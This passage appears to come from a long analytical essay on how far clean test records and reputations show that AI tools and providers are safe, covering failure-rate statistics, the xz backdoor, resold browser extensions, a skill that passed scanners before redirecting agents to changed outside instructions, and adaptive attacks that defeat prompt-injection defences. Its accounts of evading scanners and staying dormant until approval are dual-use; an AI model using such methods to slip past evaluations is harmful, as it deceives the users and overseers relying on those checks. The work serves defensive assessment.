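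The attacks also weren't adapted to their targets. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same scenarios against every model, and Wang and colleagues didn't tailor their attacks to particular defences. Real attackers can change their approach when one attempt fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, in between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Fable 5's rate of 0.4% measures how well it resisted 45 prepared scenarios, and is much weaker evidence of how long it would hold out against someone who kept trying.

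## The statistics of a clean record

If one of the office's two lookup tools has passed every test so far, how strongly that suggests it is safe depends on how often a dangerous tool would have passed the same tests. Simple arithmetic shows which failures a clean record can rule out and when further clean tests stop adding much evidence.

### What a run of clean trials rules out

If a tool has a fixed probability p of failing each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. By convention, statisticians reject an explanation that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean trials rule out failure rates of 1% or more.

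For any other number of trials, the limit is the value of p that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

The limit is the highest rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be zero. But a limit of 1% isn't very reassuring for an office that runs 50 searches a day, because it allows a failure every other day.

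*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts still has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that does so once in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

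The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. By that standard, the lookup company's four clean annual red-team exercises are four trials. Solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 53% on the chance that the next exercise of the same kind would find a serious failure (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials). One skilled exercise can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts, but that depends on how many dangerous systems it would have caught, which the number of exercises doesn't measure.

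The rule also assumes that testers report every trial. A provider that ran 20 batches of 300 trials on a tool with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch to advertise.

The "95%" in a 95% limit means that a tool with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a tool that has passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate of 1% or less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, stresses that engineers use the word "confidence" for both of these very different meanings. Calculating the chance that a particular tool is bad also requires an estimate of how common bad tools were before testing.

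### The chance that a provider is hiding an attack

Bayes' rule combines that starting estimate with the test results. It is easiest to apply by counting tools. In a made-up example, 200 of 10,000 tools (2%) are malicious. Ten of the malicious tools (5%) lie dormant, so no evaluation can detect them. Each evaluation catches 90% of the other 190, and harmless tools always pass.

The first evaluation misses 19 of the 190 detectable tools and all ten dormant ones. That leaves 29 malicious tools among the 9,829 that passed, or 0.30%.

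| Clean evaluations | Malicious tools left | Honest tools left | Chance that a remaining tool is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 9,800 | 2.00% |
| 1 | 29 | 9,800 | 0.30% |
| 2 | About 12 | 9,800 | 0.12% |
| 5 | About 10 | 9,800 | 0.10% |

For k clean evaluations, the formula is

chance that the tool is malicious = M ÷ (M + 0.98), where M = 0.02 × (0.95 × 0.1^k + 0.05).

The first evaluation lowers the risk almost sevenfold, and the second more than halves the remaining risk. All later evaluations together remove only about a sixth of what is left, because the ten dormant tools pass every time. More generally, Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite amount of testing can rule out an attacker who behaves exactly like an honest system until approval.

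The floor is roughly the share of tools that are malicious multiplied by the share of those that lie dormant. At a base rate of 0.2%, close to what the larger marketplace surveys found, every percentage in the table would be about a tenth as large. The dormant share is harder to estimate because researchers are least likely to find dormant tools. If it were 50% instead of 5%, with the table's base rate unchanged, the risk would be 1.1% after one clean evaluation and 1.0% after five, so the extra four would barely lower it.

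The second evaluation also helps only if it can catch what the first missed. If the same firm repeats the same tests, it may miss the same 19 tools and leave the risk at 0.30%. A different kind of test would probably be more useful to the office.

Evaluators could measure the 90% catch rate. Kaur recommends trying each test on a system known to have the problem, and says almost no laboratory reports the result. How often the test flags safe systems matters too. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate on its own therefore doesn't show how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

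### Takeover after the last evaluation

The calculation so far covers only providers that were malicious from the start. Suppose an attacker also has a 1% chance each year (another made-up figure) of taking over an honest provider's releases, as happened to Nx and LiteLLM.

A tool with five clean evaluations then has about a 1.10% chance of being malicious or being taken over by an attacker within a year, compared with 2.98% for an untested tool. Takeover accounts for 91% of the 1.10%. Five clean evaluations cut the chance of a malicious provider by a factor of about 20, but the total risk by a factor of only 2.7. With the lower base rate of 0.2%, the total falls only from 1.20% to 1.01%.

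If the provider halved its yearly chance of a takeover, the total risk for the well-tested tool would fall from 1.10% to 0.60%. The third, fourth and fifth evaluations together lower the total risk by only 0.02 percentage points. The office would probably gain more from asking how the provider protects its publishing keys than from waiting for another clean test of the product.

This calculation assumes that a clean record is unrelated to the chance of a takeover. A company that tests its product carefully may also guard its release system well, in which case a clean record suggests a lower risk. But a well-regarded tool may attract more attackers. The risk also accumulates, so an honest provider with a 1% chance of a takeover each year has a 3.9% chance of one within four years.

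### A guarantee based on the worst case

The calculations above needed a figure for every input, and nobody knows most of them. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few starting beliefs that the user can defend. It considers every complete set of starting beliefs consistent with those few, and uses the one that gives the worst answer. Researchers have applied it to software whose failure could kill people, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants.

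Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution and discuss a simple case first published by Strigini and Povyakalo. The assessor states only a probability b that the software has no faults at all. If it does have faults, its chance x of failing at each use could be anything. After k uses without a failure, the chance of m more is at least the smallest value, over all possible x, of

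(b + (1 − b) × (1 − x)^(k + m)) ÷ (b + (1 − b) × (1 − x)^k).

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of that record followed by m more clean uses.

Suppose the lookup tool has had 1,000 clean uses, the office plans 1,000 more, and b is 50%. The worst case is a faulty tool that fails about once in 1,135 uses. A much less reliable tool would probably have failed already, and a much more reliable one would probably get through the next 1,000 uses too. The worst-case tool has a 41% chance of getting through the first 1,000 uses without failure and a 17% chance of getting through all 2,000. The chance of no failure in the next 1,000 uses is therefore at least (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41), or about 83%.

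Only the ratio of future to past uses matters, so the same formula gives a general table.

| Starting belief in no faults | A tenth as many further uses | As many again | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

For a tool with four clean years of steady use and a starting belief of 50%, the guarantee for the coming year is about 94%. As the period gets longer, the guarantee falls towards the starting belief of 50%, so a clean record is most useful for predicting a period much shorter than itself.

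The starting belief has a large effect, and it has to come from somewhere other than the clean record. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. Applying that assumption to the lookup tool would set b to zero and remove the guarantee. A belief of 50% might be reasonable for a few hundred lines of code that a competent reviewer has read, but it would be hard to defend for a whole coding assistant.

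A single failure also reduces this guarantee to zero, because it proves that the software has a fault and no stated belief rules out a tool that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad show how to avoid this by adding beliefs about the likely range of failure rates, but a cautious assessor still needs a long record of clean uses. In one of their examples, the assessor wants to be 99% sure of 46 further uses without a failure. This requires 4,602 clean uses under a common method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and 46,861 under the conservative method, which keeps only part of that starting assumption.

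These guarantees assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use, and that the tool stays the same. An attacker can violate all three assumptions, and an ordinary update can change the tool.

### Tests that share a blind spot

Test prompts often come in families, with many versions of the same idea. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction:

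effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (f − 1) × r),

where f is the size of each family and r is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts is worth about 153 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%, though Kaur notes that using the corrected number this way is only a rough approximation.

Repeating identical requests can be even more misleading. If all 10,200 of Ahmed and Abbas's runs had been clean, the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.03% counting every run, but 1.7% counting only the 180 different requests.

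A very long clean record can even be a bad sign. Suppose there are three possibilities for a tool:

- a 90% chance that it is good and fails once in 10,000 uses
- a 9% chance that it is bad and fails once in 1,000 uses
- a 1% chance that it is bad and the program that checks its answers misses every failure

The checking program works in the first two cases. After 5,000 clean results, the chance that the tool is good rises from 90% to 98%, but after 50,000 it falls to 38%. Even a good tool should have failed about five times by then, so a broken checker is now the more likely explanation.

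Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find the same rise and fall in a more general model. Their assessor allows a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As clean tests accumulate, the guaranteed confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. They suggest that results may cluster because the tests are too easy or the checker is faulty. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few, presumably because a few failures show that the tests can detect them.

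The decline matters less if the assessor has good reason to think the software may have no faults, since faultless software would never fail however long it was tested. Salako and Zhao's early results for this case agree much better with the ordinary calculation.

A dormant attack is an extreme case of clustering. If the malicious lookup tool passes one test because its attack starts only after the office approves it, it will pass every other test before approval for the same reason, so those tests are not independent evidence.

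### Attackers choose their moment and their target

A tool might fail on only one query in a million. The office would probably never see the failure in ordinary use, but an attacker who knew the query could cause it every time. The failure rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs, and tests with typical queries are weak evidence of an attacker's chances.

Tests written to imitate attackers can differ from what users actually send. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this because there appears to be no large public collection of real attack traffic.

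Attackers can also keep trying. Three hundred clean trials are consistent with a failure rate just under 1%, but at that rate an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The danger grows faster if attackers keep what they gain from each attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

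Breaking into a provider is probably more like the second case. An attacker who has stolen a developer's password still has it if the next step fails. A record of separate, failed break-in attempts could therefore make a provider look much safer against a patient attacker than it is.

### Evidence from before an update

After an update, tests of a tool's old version count only to the extent that the old and new versions are alike. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 paper on autonomous vehicles, calculates how much evidence carries over when a system moves to new driving conditions. The assessor starts 80% confident that the system meets its safety target. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions and none from the old, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to only about 90%, where it levels off.

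Even this gain depends on believing that the system is probably no worse under the new conditions. That belief might be reasonable for a legitimate update to the lookup tool, since the provider is trying to improve it. If an attacker wrote the update, the belief is false and the old tests provide no evidence about the new code. The office usually can't tell in advance which kind of update it is getting.

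Engineers sometimes deal with this uncertainty by limiting a system's early use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, another 2026 paper, describes a method that does this for vehicles and expands their use as the vehicle builds a record of safe operation. The office could do the same after each update by first trying the new version on a few unimportant contracts. The trial would catch many accidental faults, but a patient attacker could wait until it was over.

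### Whether any record can show that a tool is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show a system to be secure. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but years without one fit both a secure system and one that nobody has broken yet, because "secure" is a claim about the future with no end date. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but no number of further years without incident could prove the password secure.

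The argument also applies to security advice. Suppose a consultant tells the office that it can't be secure unless it chooses providers with clean records. To prove the consultant wrong, someone would have to find a secure office that ignored the advice, but no observation can establish that an office is secure. Herley warns that such advice tends to pile up, because new attacks lead to new precautions and no evidence can show that an old one is unnecessary.

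Mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem either. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot point out that a proof holds only under its assumptions, and that only observation can show whether those assumptions fit the real world. Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core whose developers proved that it kept information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that attackers could infer secrets from tiny timing differences, which the proof had not covered.

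Herley's argument works against the claim that a provider is secure. It doesn't work against the claim that one group of tools will do serious harm less often than another over the next year, because that claim has an end date and could turn out to be false. Herley accepts claims of this kind. He says that a claim about security becomes testable when it specifies the conditions and an observable outcome, and that measures supported by such claims could be ranked by the size of their effect. Böhme makes a similar point by comparing security tools to a fishing net, which is useful even though some fish will always slip through, and which people can improve each time they find out what it missed.

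Researchers can also estimate how much remains undiscovered. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asks what assurance a test campaign provides when it finds no bugs. *STADS*, a 2018 paper on software testing, uses ecologists' method for estimating how many species they haven't seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. In one campaign that had found no crashes after 100 hours, the chance that the next input would take a new path through the program was about two in 100 million. The testers could therefore expect to run about 50 million more inputs before seeing a new path, which might not contain a flaw.

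Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt this idea to AI agents. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen. The limit stays valid even if testers keep checking it and stop as soon as it looks low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% limit. But the method requires test tasks that represent later use or differ from it in a known way, so it can't put a limit on the risk from an attacker who behaves differently after the tests end.

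Comparing providers in practice would take a lot of data. In the made-up example with 2% malicious tools, the yearly risk was 2.98% for untested tools and 1.10% for tools with five clean evaluations. A study would need to follow about 900 tools in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. At the lower base rate, where the risks were 1.20% and 1.01%, it would need about 49,000 in each group. A smaller study could easily find no difference even if tools with clean records were less risky.

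## How attackers earn, buy or steal a good reputation

The calculations so far assumed a fixed share of malicious providers. In practice, a good record affects how people behave, because honest providers don't want to lose one and attackers want to get one.

### Why a good record can keep a provider honest

Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that firms keep promises no court enforces because cheating would lose them the profit on all their future sales. A firm stays honest as long as that profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

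Suppose the lookup company makes a profit of 1 a month, in thousands of dollars, and counts each month's profit as worth 99% of the previous month's. This discount factor of 0.99 allows for interest and for the chance that the business closes anyway. Starting with the current month, the company's future profit is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

The company would do better to refuse a rival's offer of 80 for the customers' contracts, but if it cared only about money, it would accept 150.

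The length of the record doesn't appear in this formula. Four clean years give the company a reason to stay honest only if they bring in customers later. A company with the same record, but so short of cash that its discount factor is 0.9, has future profit worth only 10. The office would see the same test results from both companies.

Klein and Leffler also show that customers have to pay a firm more than the competitive price to keep it honest. The paper likens this premium to "protection money". If competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work, the firm earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it cheats. Spending that a firm can't recover, such as advertising its name, works as collateral because the firm loses the value of that spending when customers leave.

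This is worrying for free tools. A developer who earns nothing from a skill has no future profit to lose, so almost any gain from an attack is larger. Most people who write free software are still honest, and some hope that a respected project will lead to a job. Klein and Leffler deliberately leave honesty for its own sake out of their model, so it understates how well people behave.

In other ways, the model is too optimistic. It assumes that all customers learn about the cheating before their next purchase. If the lookup company had only a one-in-four chance of ever being caught copying contracts, its expected loss would be 25 instead of 100, and a prize of 30 would be enough to make copying them profitable. The model also assumes that a firm caught cheating can't start again under a new name. And if everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no future sales to lose by cheating in its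 final month, so a provider that plans to abandon a tool has little reason to protect the tool's reputation.

### Years of useful work before an attack

An attacker can earn a good record by doing honest work. The best-documented example is the attack on xz, a free compression library included in many Linux systems. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless change on 29 October 2021, followed by more useful ones. From April 2022, other people complained on the project's mailing list that its maintainer, Collin, was too slow and should hand over control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts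 were probably fakes created to pressure him. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a release in March 2023.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that the xz attacker, Jia Tan, mainly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including work on translations and the build system. Jia Tan also helped other projects and wrote over 500 changes in total, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Some of the maintenance made the later attack easier. In July 2023, for example, Jia Tan switched off a feature in the version of xz that an outside testing service checked, and the backdoor later relied on that feature.

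Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first change, and hid it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code, where reviewers would normally look. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then have run commands on affected servers through their remote login program.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor 33 days after the release because remote logins were using more processor time than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives updates continuously. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that Freund apparently caught it before anyone used it.

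Jia Tan earned a good record through real work. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of the attacker's legitimate-looking contributions are still in xz's source code. A reviewer in 2022 would have had good reason to approve them. Users also trusted xz because of Collin's work, so Jia Tan gained a reputation much older than Jia Tan's own.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five browser extensions that worked normally from 2018 until mid-2024. An update then made them check every hour for new code to run, and they began recording which websites people visited. Google had featured and verified some of ShadyPanda's extensions, according to a Koi researcher quoted by Information Age.

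These five extensions had about 300,000 users. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes the other four million victims to a different campaign, which put spyware in five more extensions from the same publisher. Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) is relevant to extensions that change hands, but the first five stayed with one publisher.

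Koi believes the group spent those six clean years deliberately building trust. The publisher could also have changed its mind once spying on its users became more profitable than serving them. Either way, the office's preferred lookup company has a clean record of four years, two years shorter than these extensions had.

### Buying someone else's record

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can buy a tool that people already trust. In the example above, an honest buyer would pay up to 100 for the lookup company, the value of its future profit. A thief who expected to make 150 from the contracts could outbid every honest buyer. Thieves find a tool especially attractive if it earns little but has access to a lot of data, since its owner may sell it cheaply.

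John Tuckner, who runs a browser security company, showed how cheaply an attacker can buy a browser extension that people already use. CyberScoop reports that he bought an extension called "Website Blocker" for $50, paid a $5 transfer fee, and changed it to redirect its users' traffic. He said it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes hands.

In Tadelis's model, a firm's name is its only asset and customers can't see when it is sold. Under these conditions there is always a market for names, and there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy the good ones. If only good firms bought them, customers would trust every well-known name, and those names would become valuable to bad firms too. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, adds that better firms can't set themselves apart by buying better names. These models concern firms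 that differ in the quality of their work, but a buyer who plans to steal has at least as much reason to want a trusted name.

Telling customers about a sale may not stop the buyer from benefiting from the firm's existing reputation. In Hakenes and Peitz's (2004) model, customers can see that a firm has a new owner, but the firm's reputation can keep its value because customers expect the new owner to be good too. It would be risky to assume this about a tool that can read the office's contracts.

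*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites later work by Tadelis in which owners who can sell their name behave well until they leave, because a damaged name would sell for less. This partly solves the problem of owners misbehaving in their final month, but the protection ends when the name is sold.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that QuickLens's developer listed the browser extension for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner took over on 1 February 2026 and 16 days later released a malicious update that kept the original features working. QuickLens had been clean for only about four months. ShotBird, from the same developer, had been available since November 2024 and had a "Featured" badge from January 2025. It received the badge before it was sold in early 2026, so the badge was not evidence about the new owner.

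The harm can also reach people who never installed the extension. Krebs on Security (2020) describes Page Ruler, a tool for measuring objects on web pages, which had about 400,000 downloads by 2020. Its original developer had sold it a few years earlier. It later added hidden code to pages its users were editing, which put a malicious link on a health insurance company's website.

### Stealing a record

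If an attacker stole the lookup company's account and published a harmful release, the company would lose some or all of its future profit of 100, but the attacker would lose none of it. The profit that keeps the company honest therefore does nothing to deter the attacker. The takeovers of Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and TanStack followed this pattern.

A good record makes a project more worth hijacking. An attacker with a lookalike tool has to persuade people to install it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that an attacker who hijacks a project can instead send harmful code as a routine update to people who already trust it.

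The provider's fear of losing customers still helps indirectly by giving it a reason to guard the account, but that reason may not be strong enough. Suppose a takeover would cost the lookup company 50 in lost profit and its customers 1,000. Halving the yearly chance of a takeover from 2% to 1% would save the company 0.5 a year on average and its customers 10. A company that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend 1 a year on this protection, even though its customers would be willing to pay for it.

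### Why cheap new names make old ones valuable

Friedman and Resnick study what happens when anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the other person loses 1. Everyone can look up a name's history, but a cheat who returns under a new name looks like an honest newcomer.

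If everyone trusted newcomers, people could cheat, change names and cheat again. The model's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment for a while, which makes it costly to give up an established name. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round is close to

1 − α ÷ (2 − α).

This is about 0.95 with 10% leaving each round and about 0.86 with 25% leaving, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better when there are many players and people occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore reasonable, even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

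Tool registries have much the same problem. On ClawHub, a banned publisher needed only another week-old GitHub account to return. The office has good reason to prefer a four-year-old name to a new one, if only because the older name's owner would lose more by abandoning it. But with that preference, an honest developer who released a better lookup tool last month would lose the sale.

Entry fees are a poor substitute for this distrust of newcomers. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee may keep out poorer people and still be too small to deter the richest. A $5 fee would hardly deter a criminal group, and a fee large enough to deter one would exclude many students and volunteers.

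"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favours once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted organisation would check who each person is and give them a single permanent name for each community, without revealing their identity to other members. Encryption could stop the organisation from learning which name belongs to whom. A publisher caught with a malicious skill could then return only under an ordinary name, which users would distrust. This system wouldn't prevent someone from stealing a trusted name, or the owner from letting someone else use it.

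*Skilldex* (2026), a registry for skills, reserves its "verified" label for Anthropic's official skills and offers no automatic way to earn it, because its designers expect ratings and promotion schemes to lose their meaning as people inflate them. This makes the label hard to fake, but independent developers can't earn it even with a long record of good work.

### Faked popularity

Stars and download counts are even easier to get than a real track record. A GitHub star is a public bookmark that many developers treat as a recommendation, and dealers sell stars in batches.

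*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and did almost nothing else, and for large groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short period. It found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably benefited from a fake-star campaign. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars that month had probably benefited from such a campaign.

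These patterns don't prove that anyone bought stars, but later deletions support the suspicion. About 90% of the projects had disappeared from GitHub when the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Many of the deleted ones had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers think most were malware in disguise.

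The fake stars seem to have attracted little lasting interest. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real ones. After two months, the relationship turned slightly negative. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used fake stars in a slow attack like the one on xz.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested whether higher star and download counts lead other people to download a package. In 2023, they arranged extra stars for 100 of 622 new Python packages, buying 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. In a second experiment, they downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to raise its count. Neither experiment had a detectable effect on other people's downloads. The researchers kept the increases small for ethical reasons, so a larger campaign might work better. They also warn that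 AI agents may choose packages with less scrutiny than human developers do.

Real popularity isn't much of a safety signal either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found no correlation between a server's rank by stars and its rank by security warnings. Those warnings came from an automatic scanner and include flaws that nobody could exploit, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison of actual attacks would be. Still, the office shouldn't count stars as part of a tool's clean record.

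### Which attackers a long record keeps out

Requiring a long record is most useful against attackers who are in a hurry or have little money. About 84% of the projects with suspected fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a user who refused any project less than a month old would have avoided most of them.

Longer waiting periods exclude more attackers, but only those seeking small prizes. Suppose an attacker spends 2 a month maintaining a useful tool, and the eventual attack has a 50% chance of success. Waiting one month is worthwhile if the prize is above 4, and waiting four years is worthwhile if it is above 192. The longer wait would discourage someone who wanted a few passwords, but perhaps not a government or a criminal group that wanted access to thousands of companies. Waiting may also cost the attacker nothing if the tool earns enough to cover its maintenance.

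The potential gain from an attack also grows during the wait, as more people install the tool and fewer check its updates. A tool with a long record is therefore a better target than a new one for a patient, well-funded attacker. Malicious tools with long records will tend to belong to such attackers, who are also the most likely to keep an attack dormant during tests. These tools made up the floor in the Bayesian example.

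A good record also gives users little protection if an attacker can get one cheaply. If the lookup tool took four years to build but its owner would sell it for $55, an attacker could buy the tool and its record for $55. Before relying on the record, the office should find out whether the people who earned it still control the tool.

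## Experiments on what clean evaluations miss

An attacker needs time or money to acquire a good reputation, but can pass a test with very little of either. To find out what evaluations miss, researchers in several recent experiments attacked systems that had already passed one.

### A skill that passed every scan

In June 2026 the security company AIR published a field test of a skill it had built, called brand-landingpage. AIR presented the skill as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a real Google tool. According to The Hacker News, the skill contained nothing harmful, but its instructions had the agent install Stitch's software by following a guide at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine guide. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh.

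AIR also submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it within days, so anyone who checked the skill's stars saw the count for the whole collection. An Instagram ad then brought in marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the guide with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some on corporate accounts.

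Outsiders can confirm part of this story. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compared it with the traces on GitHub, which include the submission, the review and the skill itself. The file was still there in September, three months after AIR had explained the trick. The Hacker News adds that the named scanners examine only the files they receive. AIR is the only source for the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. It was about to launch its own marketplace for skills, and a large number would help promote it.

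The main finding would hold even if the true number were a few hundred. A scan covers one moment, and the danger arrived later, without any change to the skill. A second scan could have caught the copied Paperclip skills, because those changed on the directory. But the office could have pinned AIR's skill to one version and rescanned it daily without finding anything. To protect itself, the office would have had to check the outside page each time the agent opened it, or stop the agent from installing software.

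Many legitimate skills also send agents to outside pages. Hoppe notes that, apart from the wrong address, the instructions in AIR's skill were good advice for new software that changes often. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, installed 6.7 million times, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. These are again the company's own figures, and most of those pages may be harmless. A directory that bans such links, as Anthropic's does, removes the risk but also excludes some useful tools.

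Scanners also disagree. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. The scanners probably use different criteria for what is suspicious. The article attributes the disagreement to their all ignoring outside links, but that would only explain why they miss the same skills. A clean result from one scanner is therefore a poor guide to what another would find.

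Three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits got past several of the same scanners and concluded that an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

The same problem affects tests of models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reported attack success rates for most of the defences had been near zero, but the original tests typically used fixed lists of known attacks or automatic attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

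Nasr and colleagues let attackers see how well each attempt had worked and use the result to choose the next one. The attackers were computer programs in some tests and people in an online competition with more than 500 participants in others.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks. Spotlighting, which marks which text the model should trust, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate program that looks for suspicious text, did better than most but still failed 71% of the time.

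Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON relies on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker had all the details. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers those details, since a real attacker may discover them.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases. At least one human participant succeeded in every case, but a typical participant may have failed often.

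A customer who compared these defences by their original scores would have learned almost nothing about which could resist a determined attacker, because none could. The paper can't show how often a strong defence would pass the same fixed tests, since it didn't find one. It also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether they could break a defence, not what resources they would need. A filter that stops only unskilled attackers still has some value, as Nasr and colleagues accept, and most people who might try to trick the office's assistant are probably not experts.

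### How hard the testers tried

An attacker who tries more often succeeds more often, even without a clever strategy. In the public competition with 13 models, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, the chance that a tester would have found no successful attack would depend heavily on how many attempts the tester made.

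| Attempts | Chance of a clean report on the most resistant model | Chance of a clean report on the least resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 41% |
| 100 | 61% | About 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

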